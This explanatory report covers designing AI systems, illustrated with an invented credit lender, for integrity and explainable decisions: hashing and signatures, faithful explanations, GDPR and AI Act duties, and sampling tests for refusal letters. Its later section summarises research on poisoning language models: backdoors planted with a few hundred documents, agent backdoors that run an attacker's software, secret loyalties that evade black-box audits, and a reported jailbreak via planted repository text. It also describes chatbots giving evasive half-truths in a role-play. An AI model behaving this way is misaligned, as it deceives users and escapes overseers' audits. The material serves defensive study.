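# Building integrity and explainability into AI systems from the start

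## What integrity and explainability mean, and what building them in changes

Banks, hospitals, schools and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to help assess credit, screen patients, grade exams and estimate the risk that an offender poses. People who depend on such a system may want to know whether anyone has tampered with it and why it produced a particular result. A system has integrity if its data, model and processing are authentic and correct, and nobody changes them without authorization. It is explainable if it can give a person true and usable reasons for its outputs. Engineers can try to add both properties to a finished system or design for them from the start.

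The phrase "integrity by design" has no settled definition, largely because people mean different things by "integrity". Two 2026 works, both titled *AI Integrity*, define the word differently. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) mean that an AI system is free from secret or unauthorized modifications, while Lee (2026) means that a system's values, standards of evidence, trusted sources and selection of data stay uncorrupted and open to verification. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), a paper on trust in AI, reports that the wider literature on integrity has no uniform definition either.

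### Three meanings of integrity

In computer security, integrity is a goal alongside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the system running). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty official definitions of *integrity* in its glossary. Most concern unauthorized change to data, and a few also cover accidental damage. Banerjee and Aarne apply the security sense to AI, where it means protecting the training data, the model itself and the machines that train and run it.

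Cryptography supplies two standard tools for detecting such change. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one digit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. An engineer who records the hash of a training file in March can therefore tell in June whether the file has changed. An attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat this check, so engineers add the second tool, a digital signature. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. According to NIST's entry on *Integrity authentication*, the assurance is that the data has not changed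 since someone created the signature. A valid signature therefore does not show that the file was free of errors when it was signed.

In *The Age of Integrity*, an essay on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier (2025) uses "integrity" more broadly, to mean that data is correct from the moment it is collected, through every use and transformation, until it is deleted. Integrity failures can therefore come from honest mistakes as well as attacks. He counts the undo button as an integrity measure, along with rebooting, which returns a computer to a known good state. He also considers a system breached if it cannot guarantee the accuracy of its data, even if nobody manipulated anything.

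The wider sense of integrity covers errors like the one that destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds, NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds, and the $328 million spacecraft burned up in the Martian atmosphere. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, 2025) lists the loss among its integrity failures. There was no attacker, and a hash of the file of thrust figures would have matched. A lender whose software reads monthly income as annual income has the same kind of problem.

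Schneier calls for a research field called "integrous system design". The Oxford English Dictionary records "integrous" from the seventeenth century and now marks it as obsolete. The field's basic questions would be how to measure integrity, how to build sensors whose readings others can verify, and how to recover after a breach. Schneier doesn't answer these questions, so his essay defines a problem more than a method.

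A third meaning comes from management writing. Hamilton Mann, an executive at the technology group Thales, argues for "artificial integrity", which he describes in *Can Machines Act With Integrity?* as AI that operates in line with human values. In this sense, a system shows integrity through its conduct, by keeping to its declared values when doing so has drawbacks. Mann's evidence is a role-play in *Can Machines Demonstrate Integrity?*, in which he cast three chatbots (ChatGPT 5, Gemini and Perplexity) as an employee of a company that makes diagnostic software. An internal report warns that the latest update may miss a life-threatening illness, the employee has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and a journalist asks on the record about safety risks. All three chatbots refused to repeat the company's flat denial but offered careful half-truths about ongoing reviews. Under further questioning,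 each conceded that it had failed the test. Mann concludes that integrity must be "designed, specified, and auditable".

That conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Mann used one scenario and gives no count of repeated runs, and a chatbot that gives way to a persistent questioner may only be agreeing with him. Mann's standard for passing is also debatable, because Perplexity's first answer included going to a health regulator if the company would not act, and Mann's own list of remedies includes notifying regulators first. Lee proposes a more robust test, which gives a model several versions of the same conflict of values and counts how often its choice stays the same. Lee's preliminary results for ten models show consistency between 62% and 94% across pairs of values. But the test doesn't measure whether those values are good, so a model that always put its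 maker's profit above a patient's safety would score very well. Lee accepts this, since the definition deliberately leaves open which values a system should hold.

From here on, "integrity" combines the security sense with Schneier's wider one, as defined at the start. Whether a system acts on good values, or on its declared values, is a separate question about its behaviour, and anyone who claims that it does needs evidence of that behaviour.

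### A model that nobody wrote

A hypothetical EU lender uses software to decide credit-card applications. In conventional software, an employee writes the rule, for example "refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year". A colleague can open the file, find the line and ask who wrote it.

To build a learned model, the lender's engineers instead collect, say, 200,000 past applications with a record of whether each customer repaid. They choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds in a past application, compares the model's prediction with what the customer did, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, often millions of times, until the predictions stop improving. The result is a file of numbers. If the model refuses applicants who have missed two payments, nobody chose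 that rule, and no line in the file states it.

A person could still read a model file with one weight for each input. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weights, and each weight affects many decisions. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, crudely describes such a network as a complex structure of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. This makes integrity harder to check. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but as Banerjee and Aarne point out, an attacker who slips false examples into the training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, because the examples have become part of what it learned.

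Writers disagree about what transparency, explainability and interpretability mean. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, ties each word to a question. Transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what the output means to the user. For a refused applicant, transparency would mean learning that software made the decision and which records it used. Explainability would add how those records produced a score of 43, and interpretability what a 43 means for someone who wants a card. Wing includes how the outcome came about under transparency, and she treats interpretability and explainability as one property, an explanation that a human can understand. Engineers often call a model "interpretable" when people can follow its internal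 computation, which differs from NIST's meaning. The definition of explainability given at the start is broader than NIST's because it covers both how and why a system made a decision, but it also requires the reasons to be true.

### Faithful explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. It needs its own term because a false explanation can still be clear, polite and convincing. NIST made this kind of accuracy one of its draft principles for explainable AI in 2020. NIST's wording, quoted in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), is that an explanation "correctly reflects the system's process for generating the output".

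One way to get faithful explanations is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose computation people can read without a second model to explain it. Suppose the lender adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant gets 40 points for income, loses 15 for a missed payment and gets 30 for five years at the same address. Her total is 55, so she gets the card. This calculation is also the explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from how the decision was made.

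The other way is post-hoc explanation, in which the lender trains an opaque model first and then applies a separate method to explain what it does. Such a method might take a refused application, vary it slightly (a higher income, one fewer missed payment), record how the score changes, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. It might then report that the missed payment mattered most. But the weighted sum is a second model that only approximates the first. If the first model penalizes missed payments only on accounts less than a year old, the sum may omit that condition, and the applicant receives a reason that is partly wrong. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between such an explanation and the model's true computation the fidelity gap.

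Post-hoc methods differ in how much of that gap they leave. Some researchers change a component inside the network and observe the effect on the output. Gao and colleagues consider these interventions more faithful for the case at hand. But the findings are so fine-grained that it is hard to combine them into an account of how the model behaves in general.

The survey also gives a test for telling the two families apart. A design is intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the critical computation path, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. The points system passes because changing the 15 points for a missed payment changes the total. A chart drawn beside a neural network fails because erasing it would leave every decision the same. Some designs fall in between, sending part of the information through readable components and the rest through an unreadable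 side channel to preserve performance. Gao and colleagues still class these as intrinsic but acknowledge that they lose some fidelity.

Making models interpretable has drawbacks, but sources disagree about how serious they are. NIST warns that organizations may face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Gao and colleagues accept that interpretable models long lacked the power for complex language tasks, but argue that newer designs show that a model can be both interpretable and powerful. Their survey still lists drawbacks for every design principle it covers, from slower training to reduced expressive power.

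### What "by design" adds

Explainability by design is modelled on Privacy by Design, an approach that grew out of the privacy-enhancing technologies of the 1990s and that major legal frameworks have since adopted. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to explanations and derives six principles from the seven of Privacy by Design. It defines an explanation as a statement of details or reasons that helps its recipient understand a decision better and, where necessary, act on it, for example by contesting it.

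| Principle | What Huynh and colleagues ask for | What it could mean at the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Nobody waits for a request before finding out how a decision came about | The system records its reasons at the moment of refusal |
| Explainability by default | Every decision is open to explanation without any action by the user | Approvals leave the same records as refusals |
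| Embedded in the design | Explanation is an essential component and not an add-on | A new model cannot go live until the explanation component works with it |
| End to end | Explanation covers all information flows over the data's whole life | The record includes the credit agency's report as well as the model's score |
| Visibility and transparency | Each stakeholder gets an explanation that fits, and others can audit it | An auditor can compare a refusal letter with the log |
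| User-centric | Explanations help people to understand and to act | The letter tells an applicant how to correct a wrong entry |

The end-to-end principle changes what engineers build the most. Huynh and colleagues object that much research on explanation covers only the model, which is usually one part of a longer pipeline. If the credit agency sent the lender another person's missed payment, a faithful account of the model's arithmetic would miss the cause of the refusal. They propose using provenance, a record of where data, a model or a decision came from and what people and programs did to it. They also provide an engineering workflow for producing explanations from these records, and measured the resources it requires.

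Provenance is also the clearest case for starting early. If the system didn't log which version of the model refused an applicant in April, the lender can't reliably recover that information in October. Hashing also has to start early, because a hash first taken after someone tampers with a file certifies the tampered version. An opaque model is a little easier to address later, since the lender can still apply post-hoc methods, but the lender will have to accept whatever gap in fidelity they leave or train another model.

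Essays that Schneier co-wrote in 2025 differ on how far design can achieve integrity. In August, Schneier and Ottenheimer wrote that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist and that only a change of mindset is missing. In October, in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025) wrote, "Integrity isn't a feature you add; it's an architecture you choose", and doubted whether the architecture of today's AI agents permits integrity at all. An agent is a language model that uses tools and acts in repeated steps, often on material from the open web. A signature can show that a web page arrived unaltered, but not that its text is safe for a language model to read. The August view suits the lender, which has a fixed list of inputs and files that an engineer can hash and sign. The October view seems closer to the truth for agents that read whatever they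 find.

### Why each property needs the other

Suppose someone with access to the lender's records marks repaid loans from one postal district as defaults, and the lender then retrains its model. The new model subtracts 12 points for living in that district and leaves the other values unchanged. The applicant with 55 points lives there, so she now scores 43. The lender refuses her and explains in a letter that living in her district lowered her score by 12 points and that she would otherwise have qualified. The letter accurately describes the corrupted model, but it presents the result of the tampering as the lender's policy. A reader cannot tell from the letter whether the 12 points come from real defaults or forged ones. To find out, someone has to check the training records against an earlier hash or the original loan files.

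Now suppose the defaults were real. Nobody touched the records, every hash matches and every signature is valid. The model still takes 12 points from a woman because of what her neighbours did, though she may have repaid every loan she ever had. Whether a lender may do that is a question of law and fairness, which integrity checks don't address. People can raise it only if they can see the 12-point deduction. NIST calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable, along with accurate but opaque ones and transparent but inaccurate ones. It adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is.

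Explanations can also help uncover tampering, since an employee who sees a new penalty for one district may ask where it came from. This works only if the explanation software is also intact. An attacker who cannot reach the model might alter the software that writes the letters, so that they cite the missed payment and never mention the district. The lender therefore has to protect that software and its logs as carefully as the model.

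## Writing requirements that can be tested

The invented lender receives about 100,000 credit-card applications a year. Its software reads each application form and a report from a credit agency, calculates a score, approves anyone who scores at least 50 and refuses the rest. It refuses about 30,000 people a year, and no employee looks at a refusal unless the applicant objects. The lender wants to replace its hand-written rules with a learned model built by its own engineers, but it has not yet decided what kind. Its draft specification has one line on explainability: "The system shall be transparent and explainable."

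A usable requirement has to name a reader, describe what that reader should be able to do, and include a test that the system could fail. Otherwise, nobody could show whether a system meets it.

### Who needs an explanation

Five groups need to understand the lender's decisions, for different purposes. The applicant's row in the table below includes a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the lender to decide otherwise.

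| Reader | What the reader must be able to do | What serves that purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Spot wrong data, contest the refusal, decide whether to apply again | The data the lender used about her, and a counterfactual explanation |
| Loan officer | Uphold or overturn a refusal after an objection | The effect of each input on this score, and a warning if the applicant is unlike past customers |
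| Developer | Find and repair faults in the model | The model's behaviour over thousands of cases |
| Auditor | Check the lender's claims without relying on its word | Logs, the exact model version and the means to rerun a decision |
| Regulator | Judge whether the lender obeys the law, and order changes | Records of the system's purpose, data, tests and known errors, with single cases on request |

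One document cannot serve all five. Most applicants could not use the developer's charts, and a letter they can follow leaves out most of what a developer needs. The loan officer is a difficult case because the officer's job is to notice when the model is wrong, and an explanation that only makes the score sound reasonable would make errors harder to notice.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

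The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the applicant reach a human, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

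Lawyers long debated whether those words created a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, Dun & Bradstreet also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

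The judges held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company cannot satisfy that right just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

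An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more: the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The judges did not adopt the expert's proposal. Many applicants will therefore receive explanations they cannot verify, so lenders have good reason to test those explanations themselves.

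A company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out an Austrian provision under which trade secrecy generally overrode the right of access. The lender's system therefore needs to be able to export the disputed material for a single applicant, even if the applicant never sees all of it.

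After the court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, it is risky for a lender to try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The invented lender calculates its own score, so its position isn't identical. But if its officers confirmed every refusal the software proposed, the lender would struggle to argue that they were making the decisions.

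### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act resembles product-safety law. It treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it, have separate duties, and the lender has both sets because it is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically over its lifetime | Which data to record |
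| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | How much transparency is enough |
| 14 | People can oversee the system effectively, and override it | How to show that oversight works |
| 15 | The system has an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What level is appropriate |
| 86 | The deployer gives affected people clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | How much detail is enough |

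Articles 12 to 15 were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay came partly because the technical standards meant to support the Act were late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Providers had expected those standards to explain what words like "appropriate" mean in practice.

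The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a private lender puts its system into service before December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. A lender could therefore avoid these rules by launching early and changing little. However, a learned model usually needs retraining, and lawyers may argue about when retraining counts as a significant design change.

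It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so the right may already exist. But it covers only decisions that rest on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 86, and a cautious lender would act as if the right were in force.

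The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, also limits the right to cases where no other EU law provides it. The GDPR should therefore govern the lender's fully automatic refusals. Article 86 matters more where a loan officer uses the score to decide, since the GDPR right covers only decisions made by software alone.

The purposes that logs must serve under the Act do not include reconstructing why one person was refused, a gap that engineers could easily miss. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces those purposes, which are identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, adds that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A lender could log error rates and average scores,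 argue that it complies, and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* gives the minimum retention period as six months, and an applicant may well complain after that, when the logs could already have been deleted.

### Rules for banks in Canada, and voluntary standards

In September 2025, Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a guideline on model risk (E-23) that takes effect on 1 May 2027. Banks are to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and review and monitor the riskier ones more strictly. The guideline protects the bank from relying on a bad model, but it gives refused customers no right, so a bank could follow it closely and still send an uninformative refusal letter. The EU's GDPR does give the customer a right but doesn't tell the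 lender how to validate its model. Some other laws require independent audits.

Standards bodies have tried to describe good explanations in more detail, and NIST settled on four principles in 2021. The first three are that a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, that the intended reader should be able to understand them, and that they should be faithful, as the 2020 draft already required. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is sufficiently confident. The lender's system could, for example, send an applicant who arrived from abroad last month to a loan officer, because the training data contains hardly anyone like her. NIST sets no error rate for faithfulness and no confidence level for knowledge limits.

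IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association, is easier to test against. It describes levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for separate groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. At one level for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something. At a higher level, the person can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A tester can check whether these functions exist. But developers still have to decide which level their system needs, and the levels don't limit how often an answer may be false. An applicant who is refused a loan also fits the groups poorly, because she doesn't operate the lender's software but is more than a bystander.

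ISO/IEC 22989, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body IEC, defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. It gives no method for checking that those factors were the important ones. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes explanation methods and the aims they can serve, but leaves the choice of method to the organization. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI work. Certification under it is evidence of a management process, and an auditor could grant it without checking whether any refusal letters are true.

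### From a duty to a test

None of these texts gives the lender a pass mark, so it has to write its own. It can start from the words "actually applied" in the judgment on CK's case, and turn them into a requirement like this:

> Every automatic refusal letter must include at least one change to the applicant's data that would have led to approval. A letter is false if a tester makes only that change, reruns the decision on the model version used for the refusal, and the score stays below 50. Each quarter, the lender must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of letters are false.

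Suppose an applicant is refused with a score of 41, and her letter gives a missed payment as the reason. The tester removes the missed payment and runs the same model version again. If the score rises to 53, which is enough for approval, the letter is true. If it rises only to 46, the letter is false, because she would still have been refused even though the missed payment lowered her score.

The test works only if the lender has kept the model version, the exact inputs and the letter, so the explanation requirement also creates a logging requirement. The appliedAI Institute recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each training run, which would let an engineer trace a disputed model back to its data.

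The 1% limit is a choice that can't be derived from statistics alone. With 30,000 refusals a year and a rate of 1%, 300 people would receive false letters. Someone in the lender's management should set the limit and be ready to defend it.

### Why 299 letters

The lender should use software to rerun the stated change for every letter. People still need to read some of the letters, because the software may test one change while the printed sentence describes another. Reading all 7,500 letters from a quarter would be expensive, so the tester draws a random sample.

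Suppose that exactly 1% of the letters are false. A letter drawn at random then has a 0.99 chance of being true, two letters have a chance of 0.99 × 0.99 of both being true, and for 299 letters the chance is

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495.

If 1% of letters were false, a random sample of 299 would contain no false letters just under 5% of the time, and less often if the false rate were higher. A tester who finds no false letters in such a sample can therefore reject a false rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. With 298 letters the chance is slightly above 5%, so 299 is the smallest sample that works.

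For any other limit *p*, the sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. This is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. A limit of 5% requires 59 letters, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

This test is hard to pass. If 0.5% of the letters are false, well within the limit, a sample of 299 will contain no false letters only about 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, the lender would fail the quarterly test about one time in four. It could instead check 473 letters and accept at most one false one, which gives the same 95% confidence. But it has to choose the plan before anyone looks at the letters. If a tester finds a false letter among the first 299 and keeps drawing until the result looks better, the result no longer provides 95% confidence.

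An overall rate can also hide a group that fares much worse. Suppose recent immigrants receive 2% of the refusals. A sample of 299 will contain about six of their letters, and even if a third of their letters were false, this would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate. The group receives only about 150 letters a quarter, too few for a separate sample of 299, so the lender should have people read all of them.

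### A requirement for integrity

The lender's draft might also say "The model shall be secure against tampering", which is as vague as the line about transparency. A testable version requires the system to load a model only if its hash matches a release that two named employees have signed, and to record that hash with every decision.

A tester can try to break this rule by loading a copy of the model file with one digit changed, an unsigned file, and a file with a former employee's signature. The system must reject all three and alert someone. The tester then compares the hash in each of the 100,000 decision records with the list of signed releases, and every hash must match a release on the list.

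Random sampling would be a poor way to check the files themselves. If an attacker has altered one of 200,000 training records, a random sample of 299 has about 1 chance in 670 of including it, whereas a hash covers every record at once. The tester could plant 299 random alterations and confirm that the system catches them all, but that result would apply only to the kind of alteration she planted, and an attacker could use another kind.

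### How requirements go wrong

The requirement "The system shall provide explanations for transparency" does not specify who the explanations are for, so the developers will probably supply whatever they already have. In a loan system, this might be a chart that ranks the inputs by their average influence over all applicants. The project manager then marks the requirement as met, but applicants never see the chart, and a loan officer handling an objection cannot tell from an average why a particular applicant scored 41.

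Other requirements specify a reader but produce a document that the reader cannot use. The European consumer organization BEUC warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that, without clear guidelines, Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants explanations that help people recognize a breach of the law, so they can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several member states had not yet appointed such authorities when the Omnibus became law. At the lender, a useless explanation would be a letter that reads, "We considered your income, your payment history and your address," which would be true of all 30,000 people.

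The lender's own requirement has a loophole as well. A letter that tells an applicant she would have qualified with an income of €400,000 may pass the test without helping her. The lender can close this loophole by requiring the letter to state the smallest change that would lead to approval, but it then has to define "smallest" for inputs as different as income and missed payments.

The requirement should not limit the letter to changes that the applicant could make herself. She cannot undo a missed payment, but if the credit agency has confused her with someone else, she needs to know that the missed payment counted against her. The lender should therefore add a second requirement that the letter list the data behind the refusal and the source of each item.

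## Keeping data, training and weights free of tampering

The lender's rule that two employees must sign each release protects the model only after training. By then, many people have had a chance to change it. Different people may collect and filter the data, train the model, perhaps fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task), and store and release the result. Tampering at an early step carries through to the later ones, and a valid signature can make the altered model look legitimate.

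### What an attacker could want

Banerjee and Aarne, in their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divide attacks on the most advanced models into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can take three forms. The simplest is a systematic ideological bias. The second is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The third is a secret loyalty, which in its full form would have the model work towards the attacker's goals in all kinds of situations, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers, and company insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely.

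In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a known share of the text used to train language models, then compared each model with a clean one of the same size and training. They used perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The increase in perplexity on clean text grew as a power of the corrupted share. They proved that under common smoothness assumptions this power should be 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. But the powers they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of its training, so a developer can't simply scale up the damage measured on a small model.

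Sabotage shows up in ordinary performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne think bias is also fairly easy to find, because testers can repeatedly ask the model politically sensitive questions, although people will disagree about which answers are neutral.

Researchers have planted many backdoors in experiments, but there is less evidence of backdoors outside experiments. Banerjee and Aarne treat a 2025 case as proof that such attacks already happen. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that users could later bypass the safety guardrails of the model DeepSeek R1. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the case needs independent confirmation.

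Secret loyalties are partly demonstrated and partly forecast. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise, they behaved normally. This encouragement appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who could only chat with the models rarely uncovered the loyalty, even when they knew which politician they favoured.

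In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) sort such models by how many situations set off the loyalty and how freely the model then chooses its actions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes these two scales. In Lamerton and Roger's models, only a narrow range of situations sets off the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about a model that schemes for its master in every situation, though they think current models lack the ability to do so. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is troubling, but it doesn't show that anyone secretly planted a loyalty.

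### Collecting and filtering data

The lender's data comes from its own loan files and a credit agency, so its engineers can keep a provenance (or lineage) record for every row. If the agency admits in August that its May file contained errors, the lender can use these records to find every affected applicant and every model trained on the file.

A lineage record cannot show that the agency's data was true. Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend authenticating sources and using several, so that their data can be compared. The lender could compare the missed payments the agency reports with its own account records, at least for applicants who are already customers.

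Developers of language models have a harder job, because they train on web pages that anyone can write. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They worked on stored copies of web pages, so they did not attack any real site. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a place for outside comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept the planted text on 71.9% of those, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The share of pages that would carry planted text into training is therefore

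0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. But the estimate assumes that an attacker tries every page and succeeds on every page that has comments, so a real campaign would achieve less.

The filters removed most of the planted text by screening for general faults such as repetition or poor writing, not by detecting poison. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed planted nonsense but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

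A developer can also screen training data directly for poison. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random conversations from each of their training sets and rate how worrying each one was. The model found poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher shares. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain about three poisoned conversations, so an attacker who needs a much smaller share would probably escape this kind of check.

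A reviewer who screens examples one at a time can also underestimate what the whole dataset teaches. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to teach a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. The poisoned examples alone had left it unclear which feature was the trigger, and the clean ones made it clear.

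### The 250-document experiment

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

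The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Its success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

About one in 620,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens was poisoned, so a small random sample of its training documents would almost certainly have contained no poisoned text.

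The result is limited evidence about more harmful behaviour. Gibberish is easy to measure and does limited damage, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails.

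Souly and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which companies mostly keep private.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closer to running the missing test. They poisoned the first stage of training for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's software. The attack counted as successful on a test prompt if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. When the poison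 made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the more effective of two triggers succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model and 13.1% with the smallest.

That share amounts to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues then cut the number for the weaker trigger to 2,500, still ten times the number in the gibberish experiment. The success rate for the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4%, based on a single training run. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but 250 documents clearly isn't enough for every attack, and an attacker may need far more to make a model take a harmful action.

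### Fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning may not fully remove the effects of earlier tampering, and studies conflict on how model size affects what remains. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean fine-tuning.

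The results may differ because one team planted a preference between companies and the other planted a backdoor. The preference can affect any conversation about the companies, so ordinary chat training has many chances to change it. Clean training data, however, may never contain the trigger that activates the backdoor. Neither team tested models nearly as large as the most advanced ones, so a developer cannot count on fine-tuning to repair a model.

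Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. Banerjee and Aarne expect most such attacks to require an insider, who could study the company's filters and write examples that get past them. They suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than web text. They also describe Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned examples a language model failed to filter out even when its instructions described exactly how the attack worked.

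The lender can require a second employee to approve every change to its fine-tuning data, and it can keep a log of changes that neither employee can edit. This makes an attack by one insider harder and leaves evidence of it. It fails if both employees take part in the attack, or if the second approves changes without reading them.

### Repeating the training

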